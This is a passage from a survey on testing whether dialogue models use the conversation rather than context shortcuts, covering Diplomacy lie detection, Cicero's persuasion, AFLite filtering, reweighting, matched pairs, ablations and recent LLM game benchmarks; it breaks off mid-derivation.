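More recently, *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) compared seven lie detectors on the corpus. Several combined the messages with facts about the game, but none used those facts alone. The researchers measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for lies and truthful messages. F1 is high only if a detector finds most members of a class without many false alarms.

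The best detector, PU-Lie, had a macro F1 of 0.60. It combined BERT's representation of each message with word counts and game features, and it treated unmarked messages as possible lies during training. Only about 4.5% of messages are lies, so a program that calls every message truthful would have an F1 of about 0.98 for truthful messages and 0 for lies, which average to a macro F1 of 0.49. A BERT detector with added features for the players' power also scored 0.49, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.39.

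Some comparisons suggest that knowing the state of the game helps detection. A BERT detector with game features scored 0.547 and one without them scored 0.510, but Kuwar and colleagues also trained the two differently, so the features may not explain the gap. Adding word-based features such as hedging and pronoun counts to the better detector barely changed its score, which was then 0.545.

Differences in sampling make it harder to compare studies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to look for deceptive proposals, tests its method on 1,000 messages from the same corpus, of which 8% are lies, nearly twice the share in the full corpus. The paper also finds that lies about moves, the kind most closely tied to the board, make up less than 1.7% of all messages. A detector that uses the board might therefore do well on these lies and still miss most of the others.

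A detector meant only to catch liars should use the players' positions as evidence, as experienced players do when they distrust a friendly message from a neighbour whose armies are on their border. But its score would be weak evidence that it could recognise a lie from the wording. Testing for that ability would require comparing lies with truthful messages that players sent from similar positions.

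The wording may not contain much evidence of lying. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had people mark lies in 24 new games. People told each other 45 deliberate lies, and the recipients suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages they received from other people. Only five of those suspicions were correct. If the recipients had picked 162 messages at random, they would have caught about three lies, so they did hardly better than chance despite seeing both the messages and the board.

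### Does Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan and colleagues were mainly interested in Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta that combines a strategic planner with a language model. In an online league in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. A good planner may win without persuading anyone, but many people took the score as a sign that Cicero could negotiate.

To separate the two, the researchers ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In every game, three copies could send messages and the other four stayed silent. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary English messages, only messages that discussed moves, or random messages from old human games. The researchers then estimated how much the type of message and the assigned country affected the number of supply centres a copy gained.

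Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 supply centres (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). Messages limited to moves, the most useful type, added only 0.2 more than random messages (−0.5 to 0.9). Wongkamjan and colleagues describe the effect of the country as 14 times larger. That ratio is very uncertain, because the effect of the messages could be zero or as high as 0.9, about a third of the advantage of playing France. Even so, a program predicting how well a copy of Cicero will do should use its country before its conversations.

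Games between copies may understate the value of talking to people, so the researchers also ran the 24 games mentioned above, in which two to four people played and Cicero filled the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. Its advantage was especially large as Austria, where it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people. No silent version of Cicero played in these games, so they cannot show how often it would have won without sending messages.

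The researchers did measure persuasion more directly. Before each round of messages, the human players entered the moves they planned to make, and the researchers recorded Cicero's plans as well. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in the original plan. The original plan is therefore a baseline for that player and turn.

People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts. Both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, though Cicero sent far more messages. The program that detected successful persuasion was right in 81% of the cases it flagged and found 72% of the real ones. The measure can also count a coincidence as persuasion, since a player may reconsider during the ten-minute discussion and independently choose the suggested move. Such coincidences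 could inflate both success rates, but they would not easily explain why people were about twice as persuasive as a program that nearly always beat them.

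## Filtered, decorrelated and balanced test sets

Once a context-only predictor has beaten chance on a corpus, a researcher can try to repair the test set by dropping some games, weighting some more heavily than others, comparing each game with a closely matched one, or collecting new games under different rules.

### OneCommon's two filters

Udagawa and Aizawa tested their networks on two reduced versions of the OneCommon test set. For the uncorrelated test set, they removed one of the two examples from each game at random. For the success-only test set, they also removed the games in which the players picked different dots. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

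| Predictor | Uncorrelated | Success-only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 14.28 | 14.28 |
| Context only, multilayer perceptron | 28.74 | 29.59 |
| Context only, Relation Network | 30.22 | 32.40 |
| Context and conversation, multilayer perceptron | 40.89 | 43.82 |
| Context and conversation, Relation Network | 44.00 | 49.44 |

The first filter keeps one example per game so that the usual significance tests are valid. Suppose a network is right on a share *p* of the examples, and ρ is the correlation between its results on the two examples from one game. With *n* games, the variance of its score is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + ρ) / 2*n*. The usual tests assume that ρ is zero, so they understate the uncertainty if the network tends to get both examples right or both wrong. With one example per game, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*, as the tests assume.

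This filter cannot weaken the preference for conspicuous dots. It drops examples at random, regardless of which dot the player picked, so any context-only rule stays equally accurate on average.

The success-only filter removes the games that players lost, but the scores allow a rough estimate of the networks' accuracy on those games. If players won 77% of the games in the uncorrelated set, as they did in the whole corpus, the Relation Network was right on about 26% of the lost games with the conversation and 23% without it. The conversation therefore added about 3 percentage points in lost games and 17 in won games. These figures are imprecise because there were probably only about 160 lost games, but the simpler network showed a similar pattern.

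The context-only scores rose slightly under the success-only filter. The rise is small enough to be due to chance, but there are two reasons to expect one. Players probably agree more often when one dot stands out to both of them. A winning dot must also be in both windows. A dot near the centre of one window is more likely to be in the other than a dot at the edge, so a network could gain a little by favouring central dots.

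### Keeping the games that the baseline gets wrong

A more direct approach is to run a context-only predictor and keep only the games it gets wrong. Gururangan and colleagues similarly divided sentence-pair test sets into easy and hard parts, using a classifier given only one sentence of each pair.

In the invented game with three dots, always picking the black dot is right in 60 of 100 games. Removing those games leaves 25 in which the players chose the grey dot and 15 in which they chose the nearly white one. The black-dot rule now scores zero, but always picking the grey dot is right in 25 of the 40 remaining games, or 62.5%, so the filter has replaced one context-only rule with a slightly better one. Training on the original games would not favor the new rule, but a model trained on filtered games would probably learn it.

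A test set in which a cue always points to the wrong answer can also produce scores below chance. *An Evaluation Dataset and Strategy for Building Robust Multi-turn Response Selection Model* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that choose the next line of a Korean conversation. Annotators wrote 2,220 test cases, each with a good reply and a misleading bad one, such as a repetition of an earlier line. A fine-tuned BERT model chose correctly 86.4% of the time on an ordinary test with ten candidates, but only 39.4% of the time on the new cases, where chance is 50%. When the bad reply was a repetition, the model was right 12.9% of the time. It had apparently learned that good replies share words with the conversation, a pattern that the new cases were written to break.

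Han and colleagues then trained the model to correct the errors of a second model that received only measures of word overlap. The score on the new cases rose to 43.5%, while the score on the ordinary test fell by one point. On a third test, with candidates retrieved from a large collection as in a working chatbot, the score rose only from 36.2% to 36.5%. The technique added 1.6 points on this test when they combined it with another training method. A gain on deliberately awkward cases may therefore bring only a small gain in normal use.

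### Adversarial filtering

Since one round of filtering can create new patterns, AFLite filters repeatedly. *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced the method, used it to select commonsense problems. The steps are:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part. In *WinoGrande* this was 6,000 of 53,000 problems.
2. Use the model to convert every remaining example into a list of numbers.
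3. Split the examples at random many times. For each split, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
4. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove up to *k* examples with the highest scores, provided the scores reach a threshold, and return to step 3. Stop when fewer than *k* examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

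Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, described the goal as finding the subset on which such classifiers do worst. There are too many subsets to check, so AFLite approximates the answer by removing the most predictable examples first. They tested it on artificial points arranged in concentric circles, which no straight line could separate, after giving 75% of the points a feature that revealed their class. AFLite removed most of the points with that feature. A classifier limited to straight lines then failed again, while one that could draw curves still succeeded.

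They also filtered SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, with these effects on accuracy:

| | Original SNLI (%) | After AFLite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Filtering cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000, but the smaller size explains little of the drop in accuracy, because RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random selection of the same size. A model given only the second sentence still scored far above the 33% expected from random guessing, so AFLite weakened the cue without eliminating it.

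The 10-point drop for people may mean that AFLite removes examples that are genuinely easy, a possibility Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. Its classifiers use both sentences, so they can predict an example's label simply because its meaning is plain. Applied to dialogue games, the same procedure would tend to remove those in which one player types "the black one" and the other agrees. A researcher who wants to remove only nonlinguistic bias should therefore base the predictability scores on the context alone.

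Another objection is that the result depends on which model does the filtering. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the evaluation sets of four datasets using 18 different models. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests. On MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered the set.

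The models' ranking also depended on the filter. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. On the two sentence-pair datasets, stronger filters kept more of the examples that human annotators had disagreed on, so a low score could reflect doubtful labels as much as weak understanding.

Phang and colleagues partly defend this instability as inevitable in a very hard test, because a few examples can reorder the models when they all score between 35% and 45%. Filtering with several models at once could make the test fairer to each of them, but would not remove the surplus of disputed examples. A context-only filter should be less unfair to particular dialogue models, because it does not depend on how they process the conversation. But it might still disadvantage a model that processes the dots with the same kind of network as the filter.

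### Pruning items that partial input can solve

Brown and colleagues adapted this approach to picture benchmarks in 2025. Their train-on-the-test-set method also gives each question a bias score based on how well the text-only model answers it. The designer can then remove, rewrite or keep the questions with high scores. An automated version, Iterative Bias Pruning, removes the highest-scoring questions in batches and recalculates the scores after each batch.

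For VSI-Bench, the benchmark of questions about space, the researchers first wrote filters by hand, guided by the patterns they had found. These removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. They measured the effect on a video model fine-tuned on similar questions:

| | Original | After hand-written filters |
|---|---|---|
| Score with video | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Score without video | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Difference | 12.4 | 16.7 |

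Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average, so the gain came from which questions were removed. Automated pruning at the same rate raised the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, where blind success comes mostly from general knowledge, pruning 100 questions raised another model's difference from 6.7 to 7.5, which was within the range produced by 1,000 random removals.

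The hand-written filters changed what VSI-Bench tests, because they removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues also found that their two ways of calculating bias scores selected largely different questions for removal. The researchers did not check the pruned benchmark for new patterns.

The bias score of a OneCommon example could be the probability that a context-only network assigns to the dot the player picked. Both examples from a game should stay in the same part of the data for this, because a network trained on one player's window might recognise the shared dots in the other's. Brown and colleagues found a related effect on VSI-Bench, where the score of their simpler diagnostic program fell from 43.0% to 38.8% when they kept all the questions about a scene together.

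### Reweighting

A researcher can give some examples more weight than others instead of removing any. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to QuoraQP, a collection of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not. Without the text of the questions, a classifier got 79.6% of the labels right, compared with 50% for a constant guess. It used only how often each question appeared in the dataset and how many other questions were paired with both. A neural network that used the text did little better, at 82.6%.

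Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained a network on the text, and it still learned this pattern. When they gave it 517,970 pairs in which a question was matched with itself, it tended to give lower duplicate scores to questions that appeared only once in the dataset.

Their remedy gives each example a weight based on how surprising its label is. If both labels should be equally common, the weight is

*w* = 1 / *p*(*y* | *l*)

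where *y* is the label and *l* stands for the features that leak it. In the dot game, the equivalent weight is 1 divided by the probability of the pick given the context. A game in which the players chose black counts 1 / 0.60 = 1.67 times, a grey one 4 times and a nearly white one 6.67 times. Each kind of dot then has a total weight of 100, and always picking black scores one third. In Bayesian terms, this makes the prior flat while leaving the players' words alone.

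Weighting keeps every game in the test set but makes the score less precise. A common estimate of the effective number of games is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which gives 73 for these 100 games. The loss of precision is worse if some picks are very rare. A game whose pick had a 1% probability counts 60 times as much as one whose pick had a 60% probability, so a few such games could determine the score.

The theory behind the method assumes that the features are unrelated to the label in some wider population, and that a biased choice of examples created the link. This is plausible for QuoraQP, whose makers added pairs of related questions to get more examples of non-duplicates. In OneCommon, the players themselves created the bias. A reweighted OneCommon score would therefore estimate how well a program would do with hypothetical players who did not prefer some dots to others.

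### Questions that need the history

Another way to choose test items is to ask people which ones require the conversation. *History for Visual Dialog* (Agarwal, Bui and colleagues, 2020) did this with VisDial, a dataset in which a program answers a series of questions about a photograph. Annotators saw the photograph and one question, without the earlier turns, and said whether they could answer it. For 885 questions, at least two of the question's three annotators agreed. Of these, 67% needed only the photograph and 97 (11%) needed the earlier turns. Those 97 became the test set VisDialConv.

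In a similar study, Kim, Tan and Bansal (2020), *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue*, found that 19% of 1,000 questions needed the history. They counted a question as needing the history unless both annotators considered the photograph sufficient, which may explain part of the difference.

Agarwal and colleagues compared programs with and without the history on a measure called NDCG, which gives credit for ranking every acceptable answer highly. These are the scores after fine-tuning:

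| Program | Full validation set | VisDialConv |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 70.82 | 58.65 |
| History used to interpret the question | 71.32 | 62.92 |
| History processed separately | 72.22 | 59.89 |

The benefit of the history grew from 0.5 points to 4.3 for the program that used it to interpret the question, but hardly changed for the one that processed it separately. Agarwal and colleagues report that the programs with history did significantly better on VisDialConv, but 97 questions are too few to measure the size of the benefit reliably.

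Selecting questions by their wording worked less well. On 76 dialogues from a collection about pronouns, the program that didn't use the dialogue history beat three of the four that did. Many questions contain a pronoun that doesn't refer to anything earlier, as in "Is it sunny?"

VisDialConv does not depend on a particular model's failures, but it still allows other shortcuts. One program ranked a noncommittal answer such as "I cannot tell" first for at least 13% of the questions, and such answers often score well on NDCG. A similar subset of OneCommon would contain only games in which people could not guess the picks from the dots alone.

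### Matched pairs

Matching removes a known cue by comparing examples that are alike in that respect. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) used it in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* to study alliances in 249 online games of Diplomacy. Friendships that had lasted two seasons had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for those that had lasted ten or more. A program could therefore predict some betrayals from the length of the friendship alone.

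To prevent this, the researchers matched each betrayal with a friendship that never ended in betrayal, choosing the most similar in length and in how far the game had progressed. The two groups then did not differ significantly in either. A classifier that used features of the players' messages, such as politeness and talk of future plans, but had no information about the board, was right 57% of the time, a small but statistically significant gain over the 52% expected by chance.

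Niculae and colleagues note that the classifier outperformed the victims, who did no better than chance. However, this follows from how they built the dataset. They used only messages from before the victim's last friendly act, so every victim had failed to foresee the attack. Players who noticed the danger and acted first are not in the data as victims.

Board position could also explain some of the 5-point gain, because the researchers did not match on it. A player trapped behind an ally's armies may be more likely to betray that ally and may also write differently. Matching on position would make the test stricter, but each additional variable makes a close match harder to find.

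*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) applied matching to discussions between Wikipedia editors, where some topics attract far more abuse than others. Each conversation that ended in a personal attack was paired with a civil one from the same discussion page, as close in time as possible. This produced 635 pairs. The task was to decide from the first comment and reply which conversation in a pair would end in an attack, so random guessing would be right half the time.

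A classifier based on the editors' experience and anonymity scored 51.2%, so these facts about the participants had almost no predictive value. Politeness and other features of the comments' phrasing raised accuracy to 61.6%, while people scored 72% on a sample of 100 pairs. Comparing the language result with this participant baseline makes it more convincing, although the baseline had only five features and a richer one might have done better.

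Matching also makes attacks artificially common. Half the conversations in the dataset end in an attack, whereas only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial. Accuracy on the pairs is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a program would raise in practice. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark for forecasting attacks as a conversation develops, a task in which a program must decide after every comment whether to raise an alarm. The benchmark also measures how well models revise their forecasts. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (2026) reports that people raise far fewer false alarms than the best models.

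### Collecting balanced games

Designers can avoid some of these repairs by giving several pairs of players the same context and selecting two games with different outcomes. A context-only predictor must give the same answer for both games, so it can be right about at most one. If a program earns a point only by getting both right, a context-only predictor scores zero. Goyal and colleagues did something similar with questions about pictures, matching each question with two photographs that looked alike but had different answers.

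OneCommon repeats only one context, so it offers at most one such comparison. A new collection would not need to be enormous. With the preferences in the three-dot game, two pairs of players would choose different dots on the same board with probability

1 − (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²) = 0.555

A researcher would therefore need about 1,800 boards, each played twice, to obtain 1,000 contrasting pairs. That is 3,600 games, roughly half as many as in OneCommon. The method would not remove shortcuts that rely on the words of the dialogue.

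Repeating contexts helps only if the outcomes differ. In PhotoBook, where the pages fix the correct labels, repetition only made memorisation easier.

The other main design assigns targets at random, as in *GuessWhat?!*. In OneCommon, the computer could tell one player which dot the partner should pick. But if it drew the target only from the shared dots, central dots would probably be targets more often, and a context-only program could learn this. The players would also no longer decide together which dot to choose, which is part of the coordination that OneCommon records. In a bargaining game, fixing the deal in advance would leave nothing to negotiate.

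Even a perfectly balanced test set removes the advantage of some sensible guesses. When a message fits a black dot and a grey dot equally well, guessing black is sensible in ordinary games. It is no better than guessing grey when all picks are equally common, and it is always wrong in a test set that excludes games where players chose black. People would lose points for the same reason, so researchers also need to measure human accuracy on the altered test set. They can keep the original set to judge how well a program predicts ordinary players, and use the balanced one to check whether the program can follow the words when players make an unusual choice.

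## Altering the conversation and checking the steps

Filtering and balancing change which games count towards a score. A researcher can also keep every game and alter the conversation the model receives, or check whether the model can identify the objects the players were discussing at intermediate steps. These tests measure a particular model's use of the words, which a context-only baseline cannot do.

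### Removing, shuffling and swapping

The simplest change is to remove all or part of the conversation. Training a model without any of the conversation gives a context-only baseline, which measures how well the outcome can be predicted from context alone. Training a model on whole games and removing the conversation only at test time measures how much that model depends on it. A large drop in performance can be hard to interpret, though, because a model that wasn't trained on empty conversations may behave erratically when given one.

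Shuffling the words in a conversation keeps the words but destroys their order. "The small dot left of the black one" and "the black dot left of the small one" contain the same words but refer to different dots. A model that scores equally well after shuffling benefits little from word order. Shuffling whole messages leaves each sentence readable but hides which proposal came last.

Swapping gives the model a real conversation from another game. The input looks normal, but the words no longer match the outcome. In the invented game with three dots, players picked the black dot 60% of the time, the grey one 25% and the nearly white one 15%. A program that always picks black scores 60% with or without the swap. Suppose that another program follows the players' descriptions perfectly. Its score falls from 100% to

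0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5%

because it is now right only when both games ended with the same shade. It does worse than the black-dot rule because it trusts a misleading conversation.

A stricter swap would keep the context the same. In *Deal or No Deal?*, several pairs often bargained over the same items and values, so a researcher could swap their conversations. A program that follows the offers should then predict the other pair's deal.

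### Early tests on chat models

In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) made ten changes of this kind to the input of small neural networks. The networks had learned to produce the next message in four collections of dialogues, including everyday chat (DailyDialog) and MutualFriends, the game in which players look for a friend they have in common. The researchers altered the earlier messages only at test time and measured the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. These are some of the results:

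| Dataset and network | Normal perplexity | Last message only | Messages shuffled | Words shuffled within messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, recurrent with attention | 29.65 | +4.76 | +2.54 | +2.82 |
| DailyDialog, transformer | 28.73 | +3.28 | +0.82 | +0.15 |
| MutualFriends, recurrent with attention | 10.60 | +32.13 | +1.24 | +2.35 |
| MutualFriends, transformer | 10.63 | +20.11 | +1.06 | +0.07 |

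Shuffling the words hardly affected the transformer, an early and very small version of the design behind today's language models. Sankar and colleagues suggest that it had learned to ignore the order of the words in a message. They conclude that the networks were far from using all the available information.

In MutualFriends, however, removing everything but the last message roughly tripled or quadrupled the networks' perplexity, so they did use the earlier conversation. In a set of artificial restaurant bookings, shuffling the messages also raised the recurrent networks' perplexity, from about 1 to more than 40.

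A small rise in perplexity is also ambiguous. The network may not have used helpful information, or the earlier messages may not have helped much in predicting the next one, as with a reply like "Thank you", which can follow almost anything.

*Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) describes a similar experiment in which the shuffling came before training. Networks trained on properly ordered conversations did better on average on tests of what their internal representations had captured, but by at most 2%. The paper concludes that training does not teach dialogue models to use a conversation's structure adequately. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, because they used networks far weaker than current language models.

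### Removing the last question

A game with a recorded outcome makes it easier to interpret the removal of a message. Greco, Testoni and Bernardi, in *"Yes" and "No"*, removed questions from *GuessWhat?!* dialogues in which the human player had found the object. Their best guesser used LXMERT, a network already trained on pictures and text. They tested it separately on games whose last answer was "yes" and games whose last answer was "no":

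| Dialogue given to LXMERT | Last answer "yes" (%) | Last answer "no" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dialogue | 71.9 | 50.9 |
| Without the last question | 49.9 | 41.9 |
| Last question only | 61.2 | 26.6 |
| Random guessing | 16.4 | 16.4 |

When the last answer was "yes", the final exchange was more useful than all the earlier ones together. The player had usually worked out the target by then and described it almost completely, for example by asking about the scissors on the left of the picture. A guesser could therefore do well in these games by matching a single description to an object, without combining information from several turns.

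LXMERT's lead over a simpler network that was not given the picture was also concentrated in these games, at 4.9 points when the last answer was "yes" and 1.9 when it was "no". A model could therefore improve its overall score mostly by matching final descriptions better.

A single "no" rules out little, so the 26.6% in the table largely reflects what the guesser could infer from the objects themselves. The other three networks that Greco and colleagues tested scored between 20.7% and 24.5% on the same input. These scores are not far above random guessing, which fits the earlier argument that context alone helps a program little when the target is drawn at random. A network trained without any dialogue might do somewhat better, because these networks were trained on complete dialogues.

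### Which dots did the words refer to?

Another approach leaves the conversation unchanged and checks the model's interpretation of each phrase. For their annotated version of OneCommon, Udagawa and Aizawa marked 40,172 phrases in the winning games that referred to dots. At least three people then judged which dots each phrase meant, except where the answer was obvious. The judges chose exactly the same dots 86.90% of the time.

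The researchers trained a network to predict the players' picks, interpret the phrases and produce messages. It picked the right dot 69.09% of the time, compared with 90.79% for people, but it found exactly the right set of dots for only 33.66% of the phrases.

The network's accuracy is much higher, at 85.86%, when each dot is counted separately. A program that never marked any dot would get about 80%, judging by the number of dots per phrase in the test games, because most phrases refer to only one of the seven dots. When a phrase referred to one dot, the network marked exactly that dot 36.86% of the time. It did best on phrases that referred to none of the dots, getting 83.53% right, probably because wording such as "I don't have that" makes the answer clear.

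Udagawa and Aizawa also tested whether the network predicted the pick better in games where it more accurately identified the dots that the players' phrases referred to. The correlation averaged only 0.23. They concluded that the network often predicted the pick correctly for the "wrong reason", without tracking what the players were talking about.

This low correlation is good evidence that a correct pick does not require a correct reading of the whole conversation, but it doesn't show what else led to the correct picks. The network may have favoured conspicuous dots, or it may have understood only the final proposal, which would be a partial but genuine reading. The correlation would also be low if most of the variation in phrase accuracy came from dots irrelevant to the final choice. Checking whether a context-only network got the same picks right would help separate these explanations.

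The score on phrases was low partly because the network judged each dot independently, so it often marked too many or too few. A year later, Udagawa and colleagues added a component that first predicted how many dots a phrase referred to. This raised the exact score from 33.15% to 54.94%, although accuracy on individual dots rose by only 0.3 points.

### Shade and size, but rarely position

Udagawa and colleagues then tested whether the improved network's choices fitted the spatial relations in 600 dialogues. For "left of", for example, the dots chosen for the first phrase had to lie, on average, to the left of those chosen for the second. They compared the network with versions that lacked the relevant feature of the dots. These are the percentages of relations that each one satisfied:

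| Type of relation | Missing feature | Full network | Without that feature | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, such as "left of" | Position | 65.5 | 64.1 | 95.5 |
| Proximity, such as "near" | Position | 74.8 | 61.6 | 94.4 |
| Region, such as "inside" | Position | 68.0 | 67.5 | 97.0 |
| Comparison of shade | Shade | 74.8 | 49.2 | 94.1 |
| Comparison of size | Size | 78.2 | 54.3 | 97.6 |

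The versions without a feature work like partial-input baselines for single phrases. A network without the dots' positions still satisfied 64.1% of the direction relations. Two dots chosen at random would satisfy "left of" about half the time, and a network that identified "the black dot" and "the tiny one" by shade and size would satisfy it because the player had described their positions correctly.

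Position information added only 1.4 points for direction, so the researchers concluded that the network could recognise what a player was describing but mostly not where it was. "Near" relations were the one clear exception. The full network satisfied 77.1% of them, compared with 56.1% without positions.

Shade and size, the features the network used best, are also the ones for which players had measurable preferences. A network sensitive to shade can use it both to interpret "the dark one" and to guess that people will pick a dark dot. These tests measure only how the network interprets phrases, so they can't show how much each use contributed to its predictions of the final pick.

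### A memory of mentioned dots

*Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* describes a more successful program. It scores the dots in a phrase together, taking into account their relations to each other and to the dots in neighbouring phrases. It also keeps a separate memory for every dot, which it updates after each message according to which dots it thinks the players mentioned. The study tested versions without these components:

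| Version | Correct picks (%) | Exactly correct phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dots scored separately, no memory | 71.6 | 44.3 |
| Dots scored together, no memory | 70.9 | 76.2 |
| Dots scored together, with memory | 83.3 | 78.2 |
| People | 90.8 | 86.9 |

Scoring the dots together improved the interpretation of phrases by 32 points but did not improve the prediction of picks. Adding the memory improved the prediction of picks by 12 points but the interpretation of phrases by only two. Interpreting phrases well was therefore not enough to predict the pick, because the program also had to carry its interpretations forward to the end of the game, when it made the prediction.

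Adding a memory of which dots the players discussed made the program's picks much more accurate. This is the best evidence from OneCommon that a program's predictions depended on following the conversation. A program with such a memory could still take a shortcut, such as choosing the last dot the players mentioned, but it would have to identify that dot from the words.

The main result tables of these later OneCommon papers contain no context-only score. In the original 2019 study, a context-only network was right in 32.40% of examples from games the players had won. The newer program scored 83.3%, also on won games, which is 51 points higher. That difference probably overstates the contribution of the words, because the newer program also processes the dots better. Training the same program on blank conversations would give a fairer comparison.

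### Repeating the previous pick

In the sequel with moving dots, the context includes an especially strong cue, the dot that the players picked in the previous round. Udagawa and Aizawa trained a network with the conversation, the dots' movements and this earlier pick, and then trained versions without some of the information. The two columns on the right cover later rounds, divided according to whether both players could still see their previous pick:

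| Information given to the network | First round (%) | Previous pick still shared (%) | Previous pick no longer shared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 76.4 | 96.6 | 67.4 |
| Without the previous pick | 76.1 | 83.3 | 67.8 |
| Without shade | 56.3 | 95.7 | 50.5 |
| Without movement | 75.1 | 96.7 | 67.0 |
| People | 97.0 | 98.2 | 95.8 |

When the previously picked dot was still available to both players, identifying it in the network's input raised accuracy from 83.3% to 96.6%. People scored 98.2% without that information.

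Withholding the shades lowered the network's score by 20 points in the first round, because it could no longer match many of the descriptions to dots. In later rounds where both players could still see the previous pick, the score fell by less than one point. The network probably did so well by predicting that the players would choose the same dot again, and needed the conversation mainly to detect when they had changed their minds.

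All these versions read the conversation, so the experiment cannot show how much the conversation contributed. A network given the dots and the previous pick but no conversation might also score very well in those rounds. The simplest possible rule, always predicting the previous pick, would be right as often as players repeated a pick, but Udagawa and Aizawa say only that players often did.

In a sample of 100 of the more successful dialogues, about a third of messages described how dots moved, yet withholding the movements from the network changed its accuracy by little more than a percentage point. People used the movements to reach agreement, but the network seems to have used the final positions and other parts of the descriptions instead.

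### Tests on current language models

Asadi and colleagues found that large language models can often answer questions about a picture without being given the picture. In negotiation, the results depend on the kind of question. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024) tested models on questions about the setup, such as the items and their values, and on questions about the final deal. GPT-4 averaged 81% on the setup questions, although a simple program could have looked up every answer. On questions about the deal, which required following the dialogue, most models did only slightly better than always giving the most common answer. Averaging the two kinds of question together would therefore have overstated how well the models followed a negotiation.

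He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, removed the conversation from games that language models were playing with each other. In Werewolves, a group of villagers tries to vote out the werewolves hidden among them, and one villager, the Seer, can secretly check other players' identities. In Resistance, hidden spies sabotage a team's missions. Survivor and Dead Last are about forming alliances. The researchers replayed each game with the same models in the same roles but without any discussion:

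| Measure | With discussion (%) | Without discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves win | 56 | 73 |
| Villagers other than the Seer vote for a werewolf | 53 | 40 |
| Spies win in Resistance | 59 | 70 |
| Survivor votes go to the player who is eliminated | 78 | 62 |
| Dead Last finalists agree on how to split the prize | 40 | 2 |

The ordinary villagers' votes fell almost exactly to chance (41%) because nobody could tell them what the Seer had discovered. The Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time. Resistance changed less because its players could still learn from each other's votes and the results of missions. These nonlinguistic cues would also help a program predict the outcome without reading the discussion.

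Removing the discussion also stopped the models from writing out their reasoning before voting. To check whether this explained the results, He and colleagues replaced each discussion turn in Werewolves with private reasoning that no other player could read. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of games with discussion, 30% without it, and 22% with private reasoning, so the benefit came from what the players told each other. The experiment measures the value of talking as well as listening, because the Seer's knowledge helps other villagers only if the Seer shares it.

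Even without discussion, the Werewolves ratings put the ten models in nearly the same order as the study's leaderboard (a rank correlation of 0.91). A model's place in that order is therefore weak evidence of specifically conversational skill. But the Werewolves ratings spanned 725 points with discussion and only 232 without it. On the study's rating scale, a lead of 725 points corresponds to about 65 wins for every loss, and a lead of 232 to about four.

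In bargaining, a simulated partner lets researchers vary the messages without affecting the prices. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against a partner whose program first decides on a price and then writes a message to go with it. Depending on the version of the partner, the messages either give clues to its attitude or reveal little. Three simple bargainers that concede at a fixed rate also played the same 1,800 scenarios, as a comparison that doesn't depend on understanding language. The leading models nearly always made a deal when one was possible, so the share of successful deals alone would not have shown that they differed in how much they gained and how well they used the clues.

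Researchers have made a different kind of change in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In the classic Sally-Anne story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and the reasoning model R1 were always right on new stories with this structure, but much less accurate on randomly generated stories of the same length. The stories shared no five-word sequence with a large collection of web text often used for training, so the models had probably not memorised the exact wording, but they may have learned the familiar plot. Twelve students averaged 96% on a range of the generated stories, so these were not especially difficult for people.

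### Prompts and trained baselines

The easiest context-only test with a language model is to leave the conversation out of the prompt and still ask for the outcome. Unlike a trained baseline, the model has not learned what usually happens in that corpus, so it has to rely on general knowledge or reasoning, such as the idea that two strangers would probably settle on the darkest dot.

The difference is easy to express in bits. Let *p* be the real probabilities of the outcomes in a given context, and *q* the probabilities that an untrained model assigns to them. The model's average loss is

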